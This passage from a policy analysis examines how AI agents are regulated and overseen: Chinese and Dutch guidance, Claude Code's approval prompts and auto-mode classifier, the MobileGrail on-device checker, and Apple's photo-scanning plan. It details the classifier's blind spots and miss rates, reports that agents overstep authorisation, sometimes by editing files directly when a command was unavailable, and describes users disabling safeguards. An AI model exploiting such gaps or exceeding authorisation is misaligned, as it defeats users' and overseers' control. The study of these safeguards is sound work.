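In May, three Chinese government bodies issued a broader policy on agents, as the official news agency Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Under the policy, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, users keep the final decision over what an agent does, and agents must stay within what the user has authorised. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday and office agents, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. These provisions mainly concern makers and service providers, and a home assistant would usually fall under the lighter rules for everyday agents.

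China's cybersecurity standards committee then published a guideline on deploying and using agents on 1 July. Its March draft had covered "openclaw-type" agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). Accounts of the final version differ about its audience. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) says it requires companies to carry out a security assessment before using an agent, while USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says it supports individuals as well as organisations. A practice guideline helps people comply with existing laws but is not a law itself, so any requirements in it do not create new legal duties for someone at home.

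### The Dutch warning

In February, the Dutch data protection authority warned of serious security risks in agents like OpenClaw. *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) contains written questions about such agents from Zwinkels, a member of parliament, and answers from Aerdts, a state secretary. Replying for the government in April, Aerdts endorsed the warning. She urged great restraint with experimental assistants such as OpenClaw and said that people should not use them on systems holding private or confidential data, advice that applies to both owners and employers.

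The authority can act against organisations that mishandle personal data. But European data protection law exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so someone who lets an agent sort their own email can generally ignore the warning without breaking that law.

Aerdts also listed binding duties under the European Union's AI Act. Agents used in high-risk areas, such as assessing school pupils, must meet strict requirements. The provider of an agent that sends emails or posts comments by itself must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Companies behind the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties fall mainly on makers, and none obliges a private owner to keep approval prompts on. The disclosure rule is the most relevant to Shambaugh's case, but he already knew that an agent had written the attack and needed to know who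 owned it.

### What an authority can check and require

An authority can detect some dangerous set-ups without entering anyone's computer. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reported that many OpenClaw installations were directly exposed to the public internet, and an authority can scan for these and warn the owners through their internet providers. From outside, it cannot see whether approval prompts are on, which account the agent uses or whether the owner keeps the logs. To check those things, it would have to inspect the machine or make the owner install monitoring software, and either would intrude on the private files the government was trying to protect. If it waits until something goes wrong, the owner may have already deleted the evidence, as the owner in Shambaugh's case appears to have done.

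Setting requirements for the software is more promising, though difficult with OpenClaw. It is free, so there are no sales to stop, and altered copies would remain available. An authority could still require safer defaults in the official version and check them without inspecting anyone's computer. This would burden the project's maintainers, who might have to take on legal duties designed for companies and might respond by withdrawing the program from a country. European product law treats free software differently depending on whether someone supplies it as a business.

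The companies around OpenClaw are easier to regulate. Cloud providers can check the servers they rent out, and Nvidia can choose the defaults for NemoClaw, its more secure version of OpenClaw. Marketplaces can scan skills before listing them. Scanning would protect owners who cannot read code, and enforcing it would not require inspecting home computers.

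## Claude Code: what users do with protections they can turn off

Singapore and China advised OpenClaw's users to require approval for dangerous actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had this protection on by default, and users could weaken it or turn it off. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on how many had done so, and changed the default a week later.

### The original arrangement

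Anthropic announced an alternative to approval prompts in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026. Until then, according to the announcement, Claude Code by default needed approval for every file it wrote and every shell command it ran.

Users who found this tiresome could reduce the prompts by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" when one appeared, or by writing an allow rule in a settings file. The rule `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run a project's tests, and `Bash(python:*)` lets it run any Python program. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a team can store such rules with the project's code, so that everyone who works on it gets the same rules.

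The most drastic option was bypass mode, which users turned on by starting the agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic advised them to do this only in isolated environments. Claude Code also had a sandbox, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) says it took a lot of upkeep, because users had to configure it for each new capability and anything that needed the network broke its isolation.

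### How many people weakened it

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in March. These rates aren't proof of carelessness, since most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and a user who read every one would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. This suggests that people push back when they have something meaningful to judge, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

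In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had added their own allow rule for shell commands to their settings files, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete or upload files, so the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first. If both percentages are shares of all users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent a way to do anything without asking.

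Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A person who stopped the prompts for one test command therefore counts the same as a person who removed them all. The clearest figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions presumably ran in containers or virtual machines, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the company doesn't say how many.

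### Why people stop reading

Users turn protections off partly because of the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Nobody can calculate from these counts how much riskier such modes are without knowing how often people use them safely.

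In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. The prompt doesn't show the script's contents, so someone who reads it carefully learns little more than someone who approves it without reading.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that this is widespread. It surveyed 203 developers in August and September, and 130 said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading secret files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%.

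Developers who were careful in other ways were not much more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 often approved some type of action without close review, a similar proportion to the 65 of 97 among everyone else. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without looking closely, at 70% against 43%, and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review.

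These answers are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to represent all developers. The survey didn't ask about allow rules, and it is sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it. But ignorance is an unlikely explanation for these answers, since the best-informed respondents were among the least attentive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they have come to trust the agent. A maker who treats each approval as a considered preference would therefore misread many of them.

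### Rules copied from strangers

A project can include its own rules, so the user may not have written them. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public code repositories with agent set-ups and found rules granting broad power to run commands in 67 of them (2.5%). Among the 533 repositories with settings files or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points), the share was 12.6%.

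Both are far below the 48% in Anthropic's figures, but the two sources measure different things. Personal settings normally stay in a user's home folder and never reach a public repository, and people may well be more careful with rules they publish than with private ones. Kapner and colleagues also measured only the rules written in the files, so they cannot show whether anyone ran an agent under them.

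*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files set any limits on what the agent could do. Madatha calls this finding only indicative, because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and a fragile detection method. The paper has firmer evidence that 10.1% of the files were exact copies of a file in an unrelated repository. Developers copy these files much as they copy other code, and the original may have been written for a very different computer.

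According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's files cannot start a Claude Code session in bypass mode. If the files specify that mode, the session opens with ordinary approval prompts instead.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a controlled study of whether people catch dangerous commands. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

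Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a separate model that decides whether the agent may take an action. The table below is derived from Anthropic's published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. Keeping the prompts as a second check for people this inattentive would have interrupted them often and made them almost no safer.

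Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This drop among testers is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's article, although some testers may instead have refused less because they had learned that nothing bad happened in this environment.

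The exact percentages won't carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer whose laptop holds the keys to a company's database might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Real users would need to be more than six times as attentive as these testers to match the classifier, and the artificial setting probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

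The test design may also have inflated the classifier's score, because a command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with the tester's task, and the classifier looks for actions the user did not ask for. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier is better than constant approval but pointed to the 11% it let through.

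### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model gave each session two grades, both from 0 to 10, for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, scored 7 for severity.

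Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4% among flagged sessions in auto mode, where the classifier replaces the prompts. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These figures come closer to ordinary work than the experiment does, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and the people who chose it may have worked on different tasks or with newer models. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harm rate there would look lower even if the classifier prevented nothing. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many sessions the company examined or how often people agreed with the model's grades.

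Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. An agent that can work for hours without supervision is a more valuable product, and the same article reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The study's basic finding, that people miss a lot, fits the independent survey, so there is no strong reason to doubt it, but the classifier's advantage needs more outside testing.

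### How the classifier decides

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs published in May, says that "always allow" options reduce approval fatigue but quietly widen what the agent may do, while a sandbox works only if someone configures it correctly. Screening each action by its risk could avoid both problems, but the review found no product that did this. Anthropic's auto mode, released as a preview in March, is a version of that idea.

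Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules. If one of them matches, it usually settles the matter.
2. Most reading, and most edits to files in the project, go ahead without review. Files that could change the agent's own permissions, such as its settings, are an exception.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and requests to the internet.
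4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier usually runs on the servers that host the model, so the proposed action is sent off the user's computer to be checked. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively that a bad command is safe. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, since those might contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans the files and pages and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

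Because of this restriction, if the agent deletes a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it.

The version Anthropic described in March reviewed actions in two stages. A quick first pass answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed that action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. However, the second pass also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

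Anthropic's classifier uses rules written in ordinary prose and tries to assess what a command would do, whereas AgentWall matches the command's wording. Suppose a user asked Claude Code to clear out old files, and it proposed the folder deletion from the first example. The default rules block it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, unless the user clearly asked for that. A general request to clean up doesn't count as permission for a specific deletion, so the classifier would probably block the command. If the user then named the folder and told the agent to delete it, the classifier would probably allow it.

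Claude Code has a separate check for attempts to delete the entire home folder. In the terminal, it shows a prompt even in auto mode and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The check covers only commands that Claude Code recognises, so it does not replace a backup.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's March article also reports a less flattering test than the one with paid testers. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help an Anthropic employee. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite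 the code's shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on this weakness in an early version of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode as a whole let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

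This was partly because the classifier never reviewed edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. Even among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
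|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, August: commands shown to paid testers | 11% |

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's March figures because it reflects a different kind of work. That seems right, since they deliberately chose hard cases. The rates in the table mainly show that the classifier does well when an action is plainly wrong and badly when the answer depends on what the user meant. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so their study cannot show that approval prompts would have done better. Users know what they meant by a vague request, but that knowledge helps only if they read the approval prompt.

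Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, Anthropic's changes cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. But in late November 2026, most edits inside the project still skipped the classifier, so that part of the gap probably remains.

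Results against prompt injection, a separate danger, look much better. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's models resisted nearly as well in bypass mode, where 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than the classifier. Willison wanted independent confirmation and suggested a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a set-up command that looks normal but steals data. A classifier might find nothing wrong with such a command.

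### The change of default

In March, Anthropic aimed auto mode at people who were already using bypass mode. It said switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action by hand. But from 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. The argument for the new default was that careful reviewers are rare, which the testers' results suggest.

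With version 2.1.283, the default expanded to cover interactive terminal sessions and sessions in the code editor VS Code on every plan. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) was already describing that version on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Organisations using Anthropic's set-up for American health-privacy law still start with approval prompts, as do automated runs that have no mode set.

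Before the change, users decided which actions ran, through their clicks and rules. Now a model that Anthropic trained decides most of the difficult cases by applying a list that Anthropic wrote. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also suspends the user's broadest allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise, roughly half of users would have let the agent skip the classifier for the commands that could do the most damage. Claude Code doesn't edit the settings file, and the rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules stay in force, so a dangerous variation on an approved command can still get through.

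People who had already picked a different default keep it, though Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. Anyone can leave auto mode during a session by pressing Shift+Tab. An employer can require or forbid these modes on its staff's computers.

Users can even rewrite the classifier's instructions. No request during a session can override the rules Anthropic calls "hard deny". The built-in rule in this group forbids sending sensitive data to outsiders. However, a user can remove that rule by writing their own "hard deny" list in the settings and leaving out the word `$defaults`.

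Bypass mode is still available. The first time someone uses it, Claude Code prompts them to accept responsibility for what the agent does, and it doesn't normally prompt them again. Anthropic has also added a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that the owner can set to remove one of the last remaining prompts, which covers deleting critical folders.

The new default mostly affects people who still saw approval prompts. Someone who starts every session with the bypass option notices no difference, because that option overrides any default. Those users have the least protection, and Anthropic can only hope that they find auto mode convenient enough to switch. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted it for that reason, after approval fatigue had pushed its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

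### Remove the choice, or change the default?

The evidence supports the new default, a classifier that catches most plainly dangerous commands. Most people, even developers who are careful elsewhere, don't read approval prompts closely enough to be protected by them. For users who have never thought about the setting, the classifier is a better starting point than a prompt they will approve without reading.

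The evidence does not support removing manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which requires the option to do so. The classifier is weakest when a request is ambiguous, and a user who knows that a task is delicate can compensate by temporarily switching to manual approval. None of the studies tested what happens when users have no alternative to the classifier. Users' record with allow rules suggests that many would look for a way around it or move to an agent like OpenClaw, which has no such check by default.

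Bypass mode is a harder case. Anthropic has more power here than OpenClaw's developers because it could refuse to run its models for any session that skipped the classifier. That would protect users who overestimate their caution, and perhaps other people whose data or systems the users' agents can reach. But it would also burden those who use bypass mode sensibly, inside a disposable virtual machine with nothing valuable in it.

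A narrower restriction would fit the evidence better. Claude Code already won't start in bypass mode from the administrator account on Mac and Linux computers unless it detects a sandbox. Anthropic could extend that condition to every account, so people could turn off the checks only where the agent had little to damage. Whether this is worth the inconvenience depends on how many sessions still start in bypass mode now. The 25% figure dates from before auto mode became the default.

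## Privacy: checks on the device and checks written by others

A command that Claude Code sends to its remote classifier is usually a line or two of text. An agent that operates a phone works from pictures of the screen, so a remote checker receives every picture, including any that show bank balances, private messages or medical records. Running the check on the phone avoids sending these pictures to a checker. But a check on someone's own phone can still enforce rules that another party wrote, or report the owner to that party, as Apple proposed in 2021.

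### MobileGrail: a checker small enough for a phone

In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a small model, with about two billion parameters, to check a phone agent's actions on the phone itself. Before each action, the checker receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, and up to three earlier screens with the actions that followed them. It then either allows the action or blocks it and sends the agent instructions on what to do instead.

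A checker that has only the three previous screens can miss information it needs. In one example, a user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel. The agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp at step 2 and chooses a recipient in the payment app at step 6. By then the WhatsApp screen is more than three screens back, so the checker couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen the right person.

MobileGrail therefore produces a short written record at every step, which becomes part of its input at the next step. The record covers:

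- What the user authorised, including details the agent found along the way, such as Daniel's number and where it came from.
- Anything the user did not authorise. If the user asks the agent to compare an invitation with an email, and the email says to revoke the invitation, that instruction goes here.
- What the agent has already completed, so that the checker can catch a report going out twice or photos disappearing before their backup has finished.

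Without the second heading, a planted instruction could gradually become part of the checker's account of what the user wanted. In a separately trained version, removing the first two headings cut the share of violations caught from 82.8% to 73.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tested 35 pairs of matching actions, one authorised and one not. The full checker classified both actions correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 without those headings.

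### Why it has two labels

MobileGrail labels an action "unsafe" if the action itself would break the user's authorisation or a safety policy. "Block" is the decision to stop the agent, which can come before any unsafe action. For example, choosing the wrong recipient for a transfer at step 6 is safe because it moves no money, but the checker may already block the agent. Pressing "Confirm" at step 9 would transfer the money, so the checker must block the agent then.

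The "Send" button at step 8 is harder to judge because such a button sends the money immediately in some apps and opens a confirmation screen in others. The checker can't always determine which will happen, so Zhang and colleagues don't penalise the checker for calling such a step unsafe.

Earlier checkers had a single label, so they could intervene early only by treating preparation as a violation. One of them, OS-Sentinel, interrupted 57.1% of harmless tasks in the same test. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues built a training environment of 32 apps that record what each action changes, and used those records to identify the step that caused the harm.

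### What the small checker misses

The main test used 210 recorded runs in which an agent did something unauthorised. Each had a harmless counterpart in which the agent performed a similar operation legitimately. The table gives percentages.

| Checker | Violations caught | Violations let through | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, remote | 95.5 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
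| Kimi-K2.6, remote | 87.2 | 10.0 | 20.3 | 8.1 |
| MobileGrail | 76.2 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| MobileGrail, compressed for a phone | 71.4 | 19.0 | 6.6 | 14.3 |
| The same small model before training | 64.5 | 34.1 | 58.6 | 75.7 |

The first two columns don't add up to 100 because a checker sometimes blocked a harmful action without labelling it unsafe, and a violation counts as caught only if the checker did both.

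Training greatly improved the small model, but the remote models were still much better. MobileGrail let through six times as many violations as Gemini and interrupted about twice as many harmless tasks. It did nearly as well on apps it had never seen as on familiar ones, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap. But Zhang and colleagues gave the remote models much longer instructions, with rules for particular apps and worked examples. The remote models might do worse with ordinary instructions.

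The compressed version took a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a phone chip, compared with 5.1 seconds for Gemini over the network. At 4.7 seconds each, checking the nine steps of paying Daniel would take about 40 seconds. The compressed version also used nearly 4 gigabytes of memory.

Zhang and colleagues then used MobileGrail to guard a working agent on 110 tasks from GhostEI-Bench, a benchmark that plants attacks in what the agent sees. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Completions can rise because a block doesn't end the task, and the agent receives an explanation and can go back to what the user wanted. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that MobileGrail stops halfway counts as partial, and failures unrelated to an attack fell from 37 to 31. Agents' results vary between runs, so chance may account for some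 of the ten extra completions.

### A local check beside a remote model

The agent in that test ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a model more than ten times the size of its checker. Even compressed, the agent model's weights would take up about 13 gigabytes, more memory than most phones have. A phone owner who wanted an agent that capable would normally use a model on a server.

If the agent's model runs on a company's server, that company receives the screens even when the safety check runs on the device. The model has to see a screen before it can propose an action, and MobileGrail reviews the action only after that. If the screen shows a medical record, the company has the record before the check begins. MobileGrail could still stop the agent from forwarding the record to a stranger. But running the check on the device keeps the screens more private only if the checker would otherwise belong to a different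 company, which would then receive them too.

To protect the screens themselves, a program would have to remove private details before the model received them, but an agent often needs those details to do its job.

MobileGrail also contains rules that the phone's owner didn't write. If a user explicitly asks the agent to send an abusive message, the checker should still block it, because users can't authorise harm to others under its policy. Nobody outside the phone learns of the attempt, whereas Apple's plan combined rules written by others with reporting to someone outside the phone.

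### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. It is the best-known design for client-side scanning, which means checking content on a user's device against rules written by someone else. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and the longer threat model that Apple (2021) published alongside it, the system would work like this:

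1. Child-safety organisations turn known abuse images into hashes, short fingerprints that stay the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have supplied.
2. Apple encrypts this list and ships it as part of the phone's operating system.
3. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the list. The cryptography hides the result from both the phone and its owner.
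4. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy.
5. Once an account passes a threshold of matches, initially 30, Apple's servers can open the vouchers for the matching photos. They can't open the others.
6. An Apple reviewer looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, which works with the police.

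An owner could avoid all of this by turning off iCloud Photos, but otherwise couldn't read the list, change it, find out whether a photo had matched, or stop a report.

To limit false accusations, Apple tested the hashing on 100 million innocent photos and got three false matches. It cautiously assumed a higher rate of one in a million and set a threshold of 30 matches, which would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average, so reaching 30 by accident would be extremely unlikely. But this reasoning is weaker for similar photos, because the system is designed to give them the same hash. Someone with 40 near-identical pictures of one scene could in principle get 40 false matches together, and would then depend on the reviewer to catch the error.

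### The child-protection case

Online services commonly search for these images on their own servers, where the company can read every photo. Apple argued that its design was more private because the company would learn nothing about accounts below the threshold and would see only the matching images in accounts above it. This is a strong argument for Apple's design if someone is going to search stored photos for abuse.

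The children in the images also have a claim to privacy. Sarah Gardner, who runs the child-safety group Heat Initiative, made this point in a letter that Apple (2023) answered. Every stored copy continues the violation of the child it shows, and Gardner believed Apple's system could remove millions of copies.

Apple also appears to have found very little abuse material. In 2023 it made 267 reports to the national center, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta made more than 30.6 million, according to *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* (West Virginia Attorney General's Office). These figures come from the state's complaint against Apple, and they don't measure how much abuse material each company holds. Meta runs social networks, where people share far more than they do in private storage. But Apple has more than a billion devices in use and could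 hardly have so few cases, so the most likely explanation is that it wasn't looking.

### The objections

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and 12 colleagues, 2021) sets out the security case against client-side scanning. The paper distinguishes it from antivirus software, which also searches a device using a list that somebody else maintains. Antivirus software protects the user, whereas client-side scanning "acts against the user", and this difference matters more than where the program runs.

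Much of their concern is about the list. Nobody can lawfully publish the images behind it, so owners can't check what their phones are searching for. Apple offered to let outside auditors confirm that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly, but an auditor would still have to trust that each list contained only abuse images. The requirement for two governments would not help if two allied governments submitted the same political images, and Apple could drop it under pressure. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

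A cloud service with a secret list has most of these problems too. Client-side scanning adds the ability to search files that would never have left the phone. Apple's program would examine only photos bound for iCloud, but that limit was set in software, and an update could change it. Apple can send out an intrusive update whether or not it has built a scanner, but a government can more easily demand a longer list for a working scanner than demand that a company build one.

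The scanner might also be easy to fool. Outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer a version of Apple's hashing program that was already on iPhones. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made innocent-looking pictures with the same hash as a chosen target. Apple planned to catch such false matches with a second, secret hash on its servers and with human review. It is harder to stop people from evading the scanner. In one experiment cited by Abelson and colleagues, researchers could alter 99.9% of images almost imperceptibly so that a scanner of this kind missed them. Careful offenders would probably escape detection, although the millions of reports from other companies suggest that many offenders aren't careful.

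The objection about expanding the list is the most persuasive, because it holds even if the cryptography works perfectly. But it doesn't show that Apple's system would have done more harm than good, since that depends on how governments would have behaved, which nobody could have known in advance.

### What happened to the plan

Apple paused its plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material within a month of announcing it, and told Wired in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). It chose to invest in Communication Safety instead, as AppleInsider's *Apple's plan to scan iPhone photos for child abuse material is dead* reported. That feature also checks images on the phone, but it warns a child about nudity and sends nothing to Apple.

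Apple explained its decision in the reply to Gardner, saying that scanning would create new openings for data thieves, could sweep up innocent people, and might lead to demands to search other kinds of content. It also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. In 2021 Apple had answered that question with its two-government rule and its audits. It identified no flaw in either in the reply, so it seems to have changed its mind about how much such promises are worth.

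The argument has since moved to the courts. West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026, alleging that the company's design choices "recklessly and foreseeably enabled illegal conduct" (Bloomberg Government, *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material*, 2026). A federal judge has sent the case back to state court, and Apple is appealing that order. If the state wins, a company could be liable for a check it decided not to build.

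European lawmakers are negotiating over similar questions about scanning private messages. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included encrypted messages, which a service can scan only on the user's device. By 1 December 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). An extension lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, July 2026). The negotiators still disagree about whether scanning should need a judge's approval and a specific target. In late September they failed to agree on the scanning of private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026), and they meet again on 8 December.

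### What leaves the machine in four designs

An agent's model and its safety check can each run locally or remotely, and a local check may or may not report what it finds. In every combination, the agent can also send data off the computer as part of its work, for example by emailing a file.

| Design | What the model and the check send out | Who can learn of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, local check | nothing | the owner |
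| Remote model, local check | whatever the agent reads, to the model's host | the owner, and the host if it looks |
| Remote check | whatever the check needs, such as every screen or command | the owner and the checker's operator |
| Local check that reports violations | a report and its evidence, plus whatever a remote model receives | whoever receives the reports |

A remote check reduces privacy the most when the agent's model is local, because it sends out screens that would otherwise have stayed on the machine. When the same company runs both the model and the check, as Anthropic usually does with Claude Code, the check gives the company little that it doesn't already receive.

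Apple's plan was a variation on the last design. Every photo carried a voucher, but Apple could read the vouchers only after the threshold was reached. An employer that monitors its staff's laptops may collect far more.

### The price of keeping everything local

An owner who wants nothing to leave the machine has to accept both a weaker agent and a weaker check. In the GhostEI-Bench test, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna completed 67 of the 110 tasks without a guard, and only two attacks fully succeeded. Qwen3.8-27B, which a well-equipped desktop computer could run, completed 58 with MobileGrail's help. An owner who switches from the remote model to the local one for privacy therefore loses some protection against attackers.

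The maker also sees fewer failures. Abelson and colleagues describe how spam filters learn from millions of people pressing "report spam", and how a central service can recognise the same material across many accounts. If a malicious web page misleads a thousand agents, a company that hosts their model might notice the pattern and block the page for everyone, while a person running an agent alone sees one strange event. Owners can report only the failures they notice.

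Central records don't guarantee that attacks will be caught either, since Anthropic's servers did not detect the theft of files through Claude Cowork. Makers can also find some failures without watching their users, as Zhang and colleagues did by generating attacks inside simulated apps. Simulation is most useful for attacks that a person has already thought of or a model has already generated.

After an incident, investigators would have only the owner's logs and whatever traces the agent had left on other people's systems. MobileGrail's written record could help them if a phone saved it, because it lists what the user authorised and what the agent completed. An owner who has lost money has good reason to keep that record, but one whose agent has harmed someone else, as in Shambaugh's case, has a reason to delete it.

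A local check that reported violations would close this gap, but it would work much less well for agents than for photos. Apple's system looked for copies of known images and made three mistakes in 100 million images. MobileGrail has to judge what a user meant, and it interrupted 15.7% of harmless tasks in its test. If each interruption produced a report, someone who gave their agent ten such tasks a day would send one or two false reports. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, since the test's harmless tasks closely resembled violations, but it would still be far too high for automatic reports to the police. Each report might also contain a screen from the owner's bank or doctor.

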